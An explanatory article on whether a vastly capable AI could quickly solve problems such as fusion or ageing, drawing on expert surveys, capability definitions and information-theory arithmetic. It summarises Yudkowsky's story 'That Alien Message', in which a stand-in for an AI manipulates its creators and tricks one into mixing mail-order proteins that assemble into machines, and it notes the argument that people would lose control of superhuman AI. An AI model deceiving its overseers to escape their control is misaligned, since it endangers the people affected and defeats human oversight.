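# How capable a "true AI" would be, and how fast it could solve long-standing technological problems

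## The claim, and how opinion on it divides

Since the 1960s, people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) have argued over what a machine far more capable than any human could achieve, and how quickly. The boldest expect such a machine to master, within days or months, technologies that would take people decades or centuries, such as cheap fusion power, a treatment for ageing, or molecular nanotechnology (the proposed use of machines to build objects by placing atoms or molecules precisely). Others accept that the machine is possible but doubt that it could do this so quickly.

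That expectation combines a capability claim, that a machine could be vastly more capable than humans, with a speed claim, that such a machine would quickly solve problems that have resisted people for generations. Neither claim follows from the other. A person can grant that a machine might outthink every living physicist but deny that it would put a fusion plant on the grid within a year, because somebody has to pour the concrete and test the magnets. Equally, a million systems no cleverer than a good engineer might speed technology up a great deal, even though none of them would be vastly more capable than a human.

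The British mathematician I. J. Good stated the capability claim in its classic form in a 1965 paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The line about the last invention still appears in recent work, such as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). Good's definition does not specify how long the machine's own inventions would take.

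In a 2008 blog post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, said he expected the ability of some AI system to jump suddenly, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The resulting system would be "capable of delivering in short time periods technological advancements that would take humans decades", and he thought these would probably include full-scale molecular nanotechnology. As one possible route, he suggested that the system might order custom proteins over the internet, with a 72-hour turnaround, which is the only part of the route that faster thinking would not shorten.

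People still make the claim just as confidently. Jacob Coxon, who resigned in September 2026 after three years of training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of superhuman systems able to "revolutionize any field overnight", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Popular versions of the claim often refer to "true AI", a phrase with no agreed definition. Some people use it for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Others mean superintelligence, a system that greatly outperforms humans on virtually all of them. The difference matters here because a machine that only equals a competent chemist has no obvious way to do a century of chemistry in a few days. Researchers can disagree even when they apply the same definition to the same systems. In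 a small survey of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, the outlet Cybernews described AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22% replied that it already exists, another 24% expected it within two years, and 4% thought that nobody could build it.

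### Four senses of "solving" a technology

Much of the disagreement over speed comes from the word "solve", which can refer to a theory, a design, a working prototype or wide use. Each of these stages can come decades after the one before.

| Sense of "solved" | What then exists | A treatment for ageing, as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | An account of how the thing works, good enough to predict from | Knowledge of which changes in the body cause ageing and which merely accompany it |
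| Design | A specification that somebody could follow | A particular drug or gene therapy, with a dose |
| Working prototype | One instance that does the job | Treated people who measurably age more slowly |
| Wide use | The thing in production and in ordinary hands | A medicine that regulators have approved, factories make and doctors prescribe |

The technologies in this table are at different stages. Fusion has a well-developed theory and many competing plant designs, but no plant yet sells electricity. Ageing still lacks an agreed theory, so the claim that a machine would "solve" both in a year combines two quite different claims.

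Writers slide from one sense to another without noticing. The *Superintelligence FAQ*, a 2016 introduction for lay readers, says that it took only one Einstein, working at normal speed, to lay the theoretical foundation for nuclear weapons. This is defensible as a remark about theory, since Einstein published the relation between mass and energy in 1905. But Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found nuclear fission by experiment, in 1938, and an American project with more than 100,000 workers then built the bomb it tested in July 1945. A much faster Einstein would have shortened some part of those forty years, but the remark doesn't help determine which part.

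### Work that people can share out, and work that has to wait

Suppose a room needs two coats of paint. Each coat takes an hour to apply, and the first must dry for four hours before the second goes on, so the job takes six hours. Ten painters can paint ten rooms in the same six hours, because the rooms do not depend on one another. This is parallel work, where more workers get more done in the same time. The second coat is a serial step, which must wait for the result of the step before it, so extra painters do not help. A faster painter does not help much either. Someone who paints a thousand times faster still needs a little over four hours to finish the room, because drying is now the bottleneck, the step that limits the speed of the whole job however fast the other steps become.

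A cleverer painter, though, might know of a paint that dries in an hour, or one that covers in a single coat. Everyone agrees that some steps in research require waiting. Most of the serious argument over the speed claim is about how many of these steps a sufficiently capable mind could similarly avoid, by predicting an experiment's result without running it or by choosing a line of work with less waiting.

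The *Superintelligence FAQ* gives the example of an Einstein who makes one revolutionary breakthrough every five years. If the same mind ran on a computer 200 times faster, it would make one every week by the FAQ's estimate (exact division gives nine days). This calculation rests on the unstated assumption that Einstein spent the five years only thinking. That may be roughly right for theoretical physics, but a similar assumption is plainly wrong for drug development.

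### Three positions on speed

One view is that a superintelligence would need only days to months to solve long-standing technological problems, mostly by reasoning, with a little laboratory work at the end. On this view, people already have most of the observations they need but haven't done the reasoning that would turn them into designs.

A more moderate group expects a "compressed century", in which about ten years would bring as much progress as a hundred years at the earlier pace. They think experiments would still take time, but a very large workforce of AI researchers would choose them better and run many more at once. Some in this group go further, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts decades of development in "years or months".

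The sceptics about speed hold that experiments, materials, factories and institutions limit how quickly technological problems can be solved. In their view, more thinking would not remove these limits, so even a very capable machine would accelerate progress far less than the other two camps expect.

### What surveyed experts expect

The longest series of answers comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that surveyed researchers published at leading machine-learning venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It asks about "high-level machine intelligence", which AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defines as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. On its face, "every task" includes the work of laboratory technicians and machinists as well as theorists, so the definition assumes away some of the sceptics'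 concerns about speed.

AI Impacts told survey respondents to assume that such machines will exist at some point. It then asked how likely it was that the rate of global technological improvement would "dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" as a result, within two years and within thirty years of that point. Among the 298 people who answered in 2023, the median was 20% for two years and 80% for thirty. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same two-year median for the 2016 survey, with the middle half of the answers ranging from 5% to 50%.

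The compressed century amounts to a tenfold pace of progress, at which a technology fifty years away would arrive in five. For it to arrive in one month, the pace would have to rise 600-fold, and AI Impacts didn't ask about an increase anywhere near that large. The typical respondent thinks a compressed century will probably begin within thirty years after machines can do everything, but probably not within the first two. This gives little support to someone who expects molecular nanotechnology within weeks. Sceptics get some support from the two-year figure but not much from the thirty-year one, although thirty years would leave plenty of time to build factories.

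In 2023, AI Impacts also asked a separate group to judge the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of 299 people, 29% rated the argument as more than 60% likely to be broadly correct, 24% called it about even, and 47% put it at 40% or lower. Another 282 people estimated the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two years and within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. Their medians were 10% and 60%, both lower than the medians for a technological speed-up. The comparison is loose because different people answered the two questions. Still, it suggests that many researchers can imagine rapid technological progress without a superintelligence driving it, which is a reason to keep the capability claim and the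 speed claim separate.

Forecasts of when such machines will arrive are a separate matter, and newspapers quote them far more often. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports on the edition that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. It gives the year by which respondents saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence as 2061 in the 2016 edition, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. The article gives no figure for the tenfold question. Between 2016 and 2023, the expected arrival moved fourteen years closer, but the two-year median on the speed of progress afterwards did not change.

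There are good reasons not to rely heavily on any of these numbers. They vary greatly with the wording of the question. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some people when machines could do every task and others when all occupations would be fully automatable. The two questions sound nearly equivalent, but the answers were 2047 and 2116. The people who reply may also be unrepresentative. In 2023 the response rate was 15%, and researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as the rest. Seniority made little difference to views on the chance of something extremely bad, the only outcome for which AI Impacts made the comparison. For the 2024 edition the response rate fell to 10%, with 1,580 people in the final analysis. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran that survey suspect that it under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at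 the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names.

That gap could matter most for the speed claim. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the frontier laboratories. If laboratory staff are right, a sample with too few of them would tend to be too cautious. They see systems before release, but they also have careers and shares that depend on the answer.

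The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asked its standing panel of experts a more concrete question: will AI solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? These are seven mathematical problems, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median forecast of 60%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), one quarter of the experts put the likelihood at 81% and another quarter at 30%. A proof is a purely theoretical solution that needs no reactor or clinical trial, so the experts disagreed widely even about the kind of problem where AI faces the fewest obstacles.

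The panel's median expert also expected AI to rank by 2040 as something like a "technology of the century", a forecast that people in all three camps could accept. The experts were much more doubtful about superintelligence. Murphy and colleagues note that the vast majority of the forecasts fall far short of AI company heads' claims that it is imminent. The institute at first presented a widely quoted figure from the panel, 23%, as the probability of a "rapid" scenario for AI by 2030. After criticism, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, it returned to the wording of the question, in which the average expert predicts that 23% of the panel will say in 2030 that events most resemble that scenario. Such a prediction about colleagues' later opinions is quite different from the probability that the scenario will occur.

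Most of these respondents know machine learning, but probably few have run a clinical trial or commissioned a reactor. Scientists in other fields are better placed to judge what holds up their own work, and they too are hopeful. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98% of those they surveyed expected AI to increase the rate of discovery in their field. OpenAI ran the study among academics enrolled in one of its own ChatGPT plans, who presumably like the product. The figure also comes from a hypothetical question, not from measuring actual discoveries. As EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) explains, 250 respondents imagined an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, and nearly all thought AI would bring it sooner. Their most common reason was that AI gets research tasks done faster,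 but Liao and colleagues warn that speeding up some tasks may do little for science as a whole if other essential tasks remain bottlenecks.

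## What would count as vastly more capable than humans

Good's phrase "far surpass" leaves open how a machine would be ahead of people, and by how much. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as a mind far ahead of people in nearly every field, and described speed, collective and quality forms of it. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on that chapter, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can be better by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

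A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry that summarises the book. The simplest example is a simulated human brain on very fast hardware. At 1,000 times the normal speed, it would do ten years of thinking in under four days. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs through about two billion cycles, ten million times as many. But this ratio compares components, and a single simulated thought might take an enormous number of cycles, so we can't infer from it how much faster a machine would think.

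EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* describes a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across many very general domains vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system. Companies and scientific communities already pool ability in this way on a modest scale. A hundred million AI engineers who coordinate as smoothly as a good team of ten would be an example of a collective superintelligence.

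EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is between humans and other animals. A billion chimpanzees with a thousand years would not arrive at Newton's laws, because they lack some of the abilities it requires. A quality superintelligence would likewise have abilities that people lack.

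These forms would save different kinds of time. Speed shortens reasoning in which each thought depends on the one before, and numbers help with work that people can divide. Neither makes paint dry sooner, so saving drying time requires someone to think of a different paint. A quality superintelligence seems most likely to do that, although a fast or numerous one might reach the same idea by going through more candidates.

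Speed and quality are not sharply distinct, because enough speed can in principle replace quality. A person with enough paper and patience could carry out by hand every step of any computer program, including one that amounts to a quality superintelligence, though this might take longer than the age of the universe. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* criticizes Bostrom for never discussing the nature of intelligence at any length and for using three quite different conceptions of it. The criticism has some merit here, since he names three ways to be more capable than humans but gives no unit for measuring how much more capable.

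### A formula for general intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to provide one. They reviewed the informal definitions that experts had given and extracted a common core, which is an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then wrote this as a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, meaning the person, animal or machine under test.
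- $\mu$ is an environment, a set of rules for what the agent observes and what reward it gets after each action. The rewards define the goal.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. Chance is allowed if a program can work out the probabilities.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
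- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the total. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a capital upsilon, is the resulting score.

In words, the agent attempts every describable task, and its score is the sum of its results, with simpler tasks counting for more. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with an intelligence-test question in which the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 continues with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 as the next. People who answer 10 are marked correct because they prefer the simpler rule.

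The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, earns a very high reward in one environment and almost none in others. The formula also gives chess little weight because chess is fairly complex. Legg and Hutter conclude that Deep Blue would score below a very crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score.

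Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute $K$. Suppose someone has found a 500-bit program that describes an environment. To show that $K$ is 500, they would have to rule out every shorter program. However long they wait, some of these may still be running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can distinguish a program that will never stop from one that is merely slow. A search can lower the estimate by finding a shorter program, but there is no general way to tell whether a still shorter one exists. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and says that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

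The weighting is also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An environment that takes 100 more bits to describe gets about 10^30 times less weight. A realistic model of an ageing body surely has a long description, so a machine could be enormously better than people at treating ageing yet score barely higher. The formula shows that a single scale of general intelligence is mathematically possible, but the score is a poor guide to whether a machine could build a fusion plant.

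### Thresholds that refer to people

Most writers therefore define their thresholds by comparison with humans. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper, grades systems by performance and generality. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system at least the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system (later renamed "Exceptional") at least the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each system is also classed as narrow or general, and a general system must reach its performance level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

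"Levels of AGI" classifies AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, as superhuman but narrow. The paper reserves the term superintelligence for systems that are both superhuman and general. It suggests such systems might also do things no human can, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals.

The percentiles refer only to people who have the skill in question, so "Competent" in chemistry means as good as a middling chemist. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, instead uses a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The median member of that group knows very little chemistry. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further and argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ so much in education, culture and access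 to tools.

According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to treating generality as all or nothing. They propose levels of generality for AI agents instead in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, defines five levels of AI capability. The first three concern work inside an AI company. An automated coder could replace the company's whole coding staff. A superhuman AI researcher could also take over the research, and a superintelligent AI researcher would be far better at it than the best person there. The last two levels extend beyond AI research. A system at the fourth level would match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A superintelligence would lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

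This definition is one of the few that state how large the lead must be, but applying it requires a scale for measuring ability. In chess, the best players are rated around 2,850 and a typical grandmaster about 2,500, so a chess superintelligence would need a rating of about 3,550. The strongest programs are rated at about that level, although computer rating lists don't line up exactly with human ones. No comparable rating exists for materials scientists or surgeons.

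Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described his threshold in a 2024 essay as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Each member would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. It would have no body but could operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Millions of copies would run at once, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei's forecast of rapid progress depends on all of these features, not only on intelligence.

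*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system with roughly the ability of a median human. It defines superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and would finish in a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology, textbooks and education of 2010, because otherwise they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

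Ten thousand experts working for ten years do 100,000 person-years of work. Fifty thousand do 500,000, or about 12,500 forty-year careers. A superintelligence would have to do better than that within a single year. CERN, the European physics laboratory, built the Large Hadron Collider between 1998 and 2008 with more than 10,000 scientists and engineers. Many of them worked on it only part of the time, so the project probably took less than 100,000 person-years.

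The collider also shows that the definition is ambiguous about where a problem ends. The collider has 1,232 main bending magnets, which factories had to make and crews had to lower into a tunnel. If the problem includes making and installing them, any system that meets the definition can speed up factories tenfold. The speed claim would then be true by definition, and the argument would be about whether such a system could exist. If the problem ends with a complete design, the definition doesn't cover factories. This narrower reading seems fairer, because Genewein and colleagues accept elsewhere that building things takes time.

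They also consider a stricter test, "human obsolescence", which a system would pass if it performed virtually the same alone as with a large group of humans helping. They decide against it, partly because it could lead readers to conclude wrongly that people would no longer matter.

| Threshold | Would qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | A simulated brain at enormous speed; a vast, well-run team of ordinary AI systems | AlphaFold |
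| Top general level of Morris and colleagues | A system slightly better than the best specialist in every field | A system of average skill, however many copies run |
| AI Futures Project's superintelligence | A system far ahead of the best specialist in virtually every field | A system only slightly ahead of the best specialists |
| Amodei's "country of geniuses" | Millions of fast copies of a mind somewhat above Nobel level | One brilliant system that runs as a single copy |
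| Superintelligence of Genewein and colleagues | A very large, fast and well-coordinated body of expert systems | A lone system at human speed and slightly above the best specialist |

### What digital minds have that people lack

People who expect machines to pass any of these thresholds usually start from the differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital intelligence, all of which grow as computing power increases. Most of these advantages fit one of Bostrom's forms better than the others, though Genewein and colleagues do not sort them that way.

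| Advantage | What it allows | Form it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Taking in several books within seconds | Speed |
| Internal processing speed | Faster steps of thought, or more lines of thought at once | Speed |
| Working memory and memorisation | Keeping far more material in view than a person can | Quality, and some speed |
| Independence from particular hardware | Moving to a faster computer, or spreading over several | Speed and collective |
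| Exact copying | Starting, stopping and backing up any number of trained experts | Collective |
| Sharing of experience | Passing on what one copy has learned, without a lesson or a textbook | Collective, and some quality |

An AI can be copied, so a company with one good AI chemist needs only enough computers to run a thousand of them. A society that wants another thousand human chemists has to wait about twenty-five years, and not all of them will be good. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Ten years of that growth would multiply it by ten billion, enough to run more copies than there are people for each copy running now. They don't claim that the trend will last that long, and more advanced systems may each need far more computing power.

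The list gives the least support for an advantage in quality. A large memory should help with some problems, since an idea from one field often solves a problem in another, but neither memory nor speed guarantees better ideas. Genewein and colleagues cite an argument by Neil Lawrence that may even favour people. Humans take in and pass on information slowly, so they have to form deep, compact models of the world. A machine with fast input and output may never need such models, and so may not learn to form them. Training on human writing seems to transfer many human abstractions, but it is unclear whether this is enough. AlphaFold shows that a machine can give better answers than the best scientists, at least on one task with a great deal of data.

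### Uneven ability

Present AI systems are better than humans at some tasks and worse at others, a pattern people call jagged or spiky. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes "pockets" of high competence beside "holes" of high error, often on questions that look similar to the user. It cites a field experiment in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks but made them worse at others that seemed similar.

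In Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that jagged systems can already be superintelligent. He says computers have long had superhuman memory and calculating speed, but could not use them on most intellectual work because they could not handle language and concepts. Language models added that ability at roughly human level, and the combination can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, which no person can do. He adds that humans are jagged too. Chimpanzees have better working memory and rabbits have sharper hearing, yet nobody concludes that people are not truly intelligent.

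Smith also suspects that AI may never greatly exceed thoughtful people in taste, judgement or intuition, because people may already be close to the limit there. Such an AI would be superintelligent in speed and memory, but the quality of its thinking would be near the human level.

Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that AI systems "are already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics, though they can still fall short in common sense. He expects superintelligence perhaps a year to 18 months from now, so he evidently doesn't think a lead in mathematics is enough to qualify.

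Morris, Genewein and their respective colleagues treat generality as essential, so a system with large gaps fails no matter how well it does elsewhere. To show where a system's gaps are, Burnell and colleagues propose dividing cognition into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition, and plotting where the system falls in the human range on each. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, while one with a serious weakness in any of them would probably be unable to do some work that most people can do. Burnell and colleagues want testers to examine the complete system with its tools, though they admit that the same model then looks more intelligent when someone builds better software around it.

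This is partly a dispute over the word "superintelligent", so Smith can apply it to present systems without contradicting anyone who uses Bostrom's definition. Where those systems are weak matters more for technology. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities in several AI systems and found a similar pattern of strengths and weaknesses in all of them. Semantic memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities. Action planning, instrumental reasoning (working out the means to an end) and object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) were among the weakest. Two Gemini 3 models scored highest, and newer systems may have a different pattern.

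If that profile persists, AI would be well suited to reviewing literature but badly suited to running a year of experiments, where somebody has to order parts, notice that a sample is missing and change the plan. People would have to do those tasks, and that part of the work would go at their pace. Proofs need no samples, which may be one reason the claims of superintelligence came first in mathematics.

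### Whether intelligence is one scale

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, doubt that the question of how far a machine is above humans has a good answer. They argue that intelligence is not a single quantity, so mice, people and superintelligence can't be ranked on one scale. They would rather ask about power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Humans have become able to alter the climate, though their brains are much the same as they were 10,000 years ago, because they have gained tools and knowledge. AI tools also make the people who have them more powerful, so "human ability" is not a fixed level that a machine passes once.

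The Legg-Hutter formula gives an agent a single score only because its designers chose how to weight the tasks. A different weighting could reverse the ranking of two agents, so the objection still applies.

A better reply avoids the scale. If one system does better than another at every task, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted. Genewein and colleagues use roughly this test, comparing results on virtually all tasks. They also keep the human benchmark from moving by limiting their experts to 2010 technology. The objection still applies to jagged systems, which are ahead on some tasks and behind on others. Nor does this reply answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about power, since a machine could be better than every group of experts at designing reactors and still lack a site, a licence and a supply of steel.

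### Thresholds that bear on the speed of technology

Percentile levels are a poor guide to speed, because a system that slightly outperforms every human gets the same top level as one that outperforms them all by a wide margin. Morris and colleagues also leave out physical tasks, and count what a system could do rather than what anyone has deployed. A system could therefore reach the top level without bringing any technology into wide use.

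Measures of work done per year are more useful. At the low end of Amodei's figures, a million copies at ten times human speed would supply ten million person-years of expert thought each year. That is twenty to a hundred times the 100,000 to 500,000 person-years in the DeepMind definition. So a "country of geniuses" could comfortably pass this threshold through speed and numbers, which are mainly what the compressed century needs, even if no member were much cleverer than the best living scientists. The copies would have to coordinate well, and the problem would have to be one that can be divided among many minds.

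The expectation of days to months depends on how few experiments a mind needs to reach a correct answer, which person-years do not measure. In theory, AIXI is the most data-efficient agent possible, in the sense that it makes the fewest prediction errors for the observations it has had, averaged over all computable environments. Among the practical thresholds, the AI Futures Project's comes closest to measuring data efficiency, because it rates AI researchers partly on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments that teach a lot, but it covers only AI research. None of these definitions specifies how much less experimental evidence a superintelligence would need than a good human team in chemistry, medicine or fusion.

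## The view that thinking does most of the work

People who expect a superintelligence to solve old technological problems within days or months think it would need far fewer experiments than human scientists do. Yudkowsky has argued this at the greatest length. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion from the speed at which digital minds could invent things. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about superhuman AI for a general audience. Its main argument, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that people would by default lose control of such a system.

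The case for speed has four premises:

1. Human science uses its evidence wastefully. Observations often sit in the literature for years before anyone draws the conclusion they already supported.
2. People have already recorded much of the evidence that new technologies require.
3. A faster and better reasoner needs fewer experiments, because it chooses more informative ones and learns more from each.
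4. Existing laboratories and suppliers can carry out the machine's designs, so it doesn't have to build an industry of its own first.

If all four are true, most research time is spent thinking, and a fast machine could do that thinking in hours. A few experiments and deliveries would remain, each taking days or weeks.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky presented much of this case as a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). It takes place in a world where the average person would score 140 on our IQ scale and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, one star each second becomes either 256 times brighter or 256 times dimmer. The stars lie at very different distances, yet their light reaches Earth in perfect sequence, so most people think the changes are a message in binary digits, or bits.

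Researchers find structure almost immediately. Each group of 32 bits resembles the one before it and divides naturally into four groups of eight. After about five hours, at bit 16,385, the message starts to roughly repeat itself. Since 16,384 is 512 times 32, this looks like the start of a new row in a picture 512 cells wide. The stars stop after 256 rows, which take a month and a half to send. The whole picture is 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, smaller than most phone photographs.

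Nothing more arrives for ten years. Physicists and cryptographers spend that time studying this one picture, and two theories survive. In one, the picture is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. In the other, it is a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to a fixed rule. To guard against theories that merely fit the data, the researchers show gifted students only the first 32 rows and test how well their theories predict the other 224.

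When the second picture arrives, its first 128 bits already fit small movements in the five-dimensional space and look nothing like the next step of any leading automaton. Researchers work out equations for the movement. They have to revise these heavily when the third picture arrives another ten years later, because it contains information about acceleration. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. They have learned much of the physics of another universe from a few frames of video.

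Millennia later, the beings in the pictures are slowly making signs to teach humanity the word "rock". People conclude that these senders are not very bright, and that our universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. They study the senders' psychology and talk their way onto the senders' internet. There they read a handful of physics papers and learn far more from the experiments than the senders did. After about a century of work on the senders' equivalent of protein folding, they trick somebody into mixing mail-order proteins that assemble into tiny machines. Only three days have passed for the senders since they began to speak, compared with half a billion years for humanity.

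By then the reader has realised that humanity represents the AI. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently.

In the story, a whole planet of gifted people thinks for half a billion years in three days, a speed-up of about 60 billion times. At 100 times human speed, the top of Amodei's range, ten years of thought about one frame would take about five weeks. The story makes it plausible that an enormous amount of thought could extract a great deal from a little data, but it is less helpful for estimating how much thought a machine that people could actually build would need.

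Humanity also starts with physics, mathematics and biology built on thousands of years of observing its own world, so the fair comparison is with an AI that has read the scientific literature, not one that starts from nothing. And because this is fiction, the author decides whether the theories work.

### Counting evidence in bits

The story relies on simple arithmetic. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides one bit of evidence if both answers are equally likely. To find a number between 1 and 16, someone can ask whether it is above 8, then keep halving the remaining range. Four questions are enough, because 2^4 is 16. In general, *n* bits of evidence can single out at most one of 2^*n* equally likely hypotheses. Ten bits can pick one out of 1,024, and twenty can pick one out of 1,048,576.

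Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) applies this to scientific theories. Suppose there are 100 million equally likely hypotheses and one is true. If each false hypothesis has a one-in-a-million chance of passing a test, passing it supplies about 20 bits of evidence, but about a hundred false hypotheses will still pass.

The odds in favour of the true hypothesis start at 1 to 100 million, so making it more likely than not takes about 27 bits of evidence. That multiplies the odds by 2^27, or about 134 million, which gives odds of 1.34 to 1 and a probability of 57%. Another seven bits raise the probability above 99%. Most of the evidence is therefore needed to find the right hypothesis, and much less to become confident of it. Yudkowsky uses this to defend Einstein's remark that his theory of gravity was correct whatever the astronomers found. If Einstein had enough evidence to pick the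 right equations out of so many possibilities, he probably had enough to be nearly sure of them.

A commenter under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) reports Yudkowsky's estimate that about 500 bits would specify the laws of physics. A single picture in the story contains more than 8,000 times as many bits. By this crude count, scientists use far more data than they strictly need.

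But a bit of data is often much less than a bit of evidence. *That Alien Message* acknowledges this when it sets out the theoretical limit. One more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, a repeated bit adds nothing, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity carries no information about it. For example, a million photographs of apples would not help predict what a drug does to the liver.

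Finding the right hypothesis also takes computation. There are 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, possible 500-bit descriptions, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. The ideal method, Solomonoff induction, assigns a weight to every hypothesis that a computer program could express and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Simpler hypotheses get more weight, much as simpler environments do in the Legg-Hutter formula. No computer can run this method. Yudkowsky uses it only to show how high the theoretical limit is, and says he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to it. A real machine would need shortcuts to find good hypotheses without a full search, and the arithmetic does not show how good those shortcuts could be.

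The same reasoning applies to planning experiments. Suppose a disease has a million equally likely explanations, and each experiment takes a month and gives a yes-or-no answer. A team that learns a tenth of a bit from each experiment needs about 200 of them, or almost 17 years if it runs them one after another. A perfect planner needs only 20, which would take 20 months. It could finish in one month by numbering the explanations in binary and running all 20 experiments at once, with each determining one digit.

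Laboratories already do something similar when they pool blood samples to find the few infected ones. An experiment can rarely divide the possible explanations of a disease so neatly. Still, the example shows how a better reasoner could save years of waiting without making any single experiment faster, though it would still need at least the month that one experiment takes.

### Einstein as a precedent

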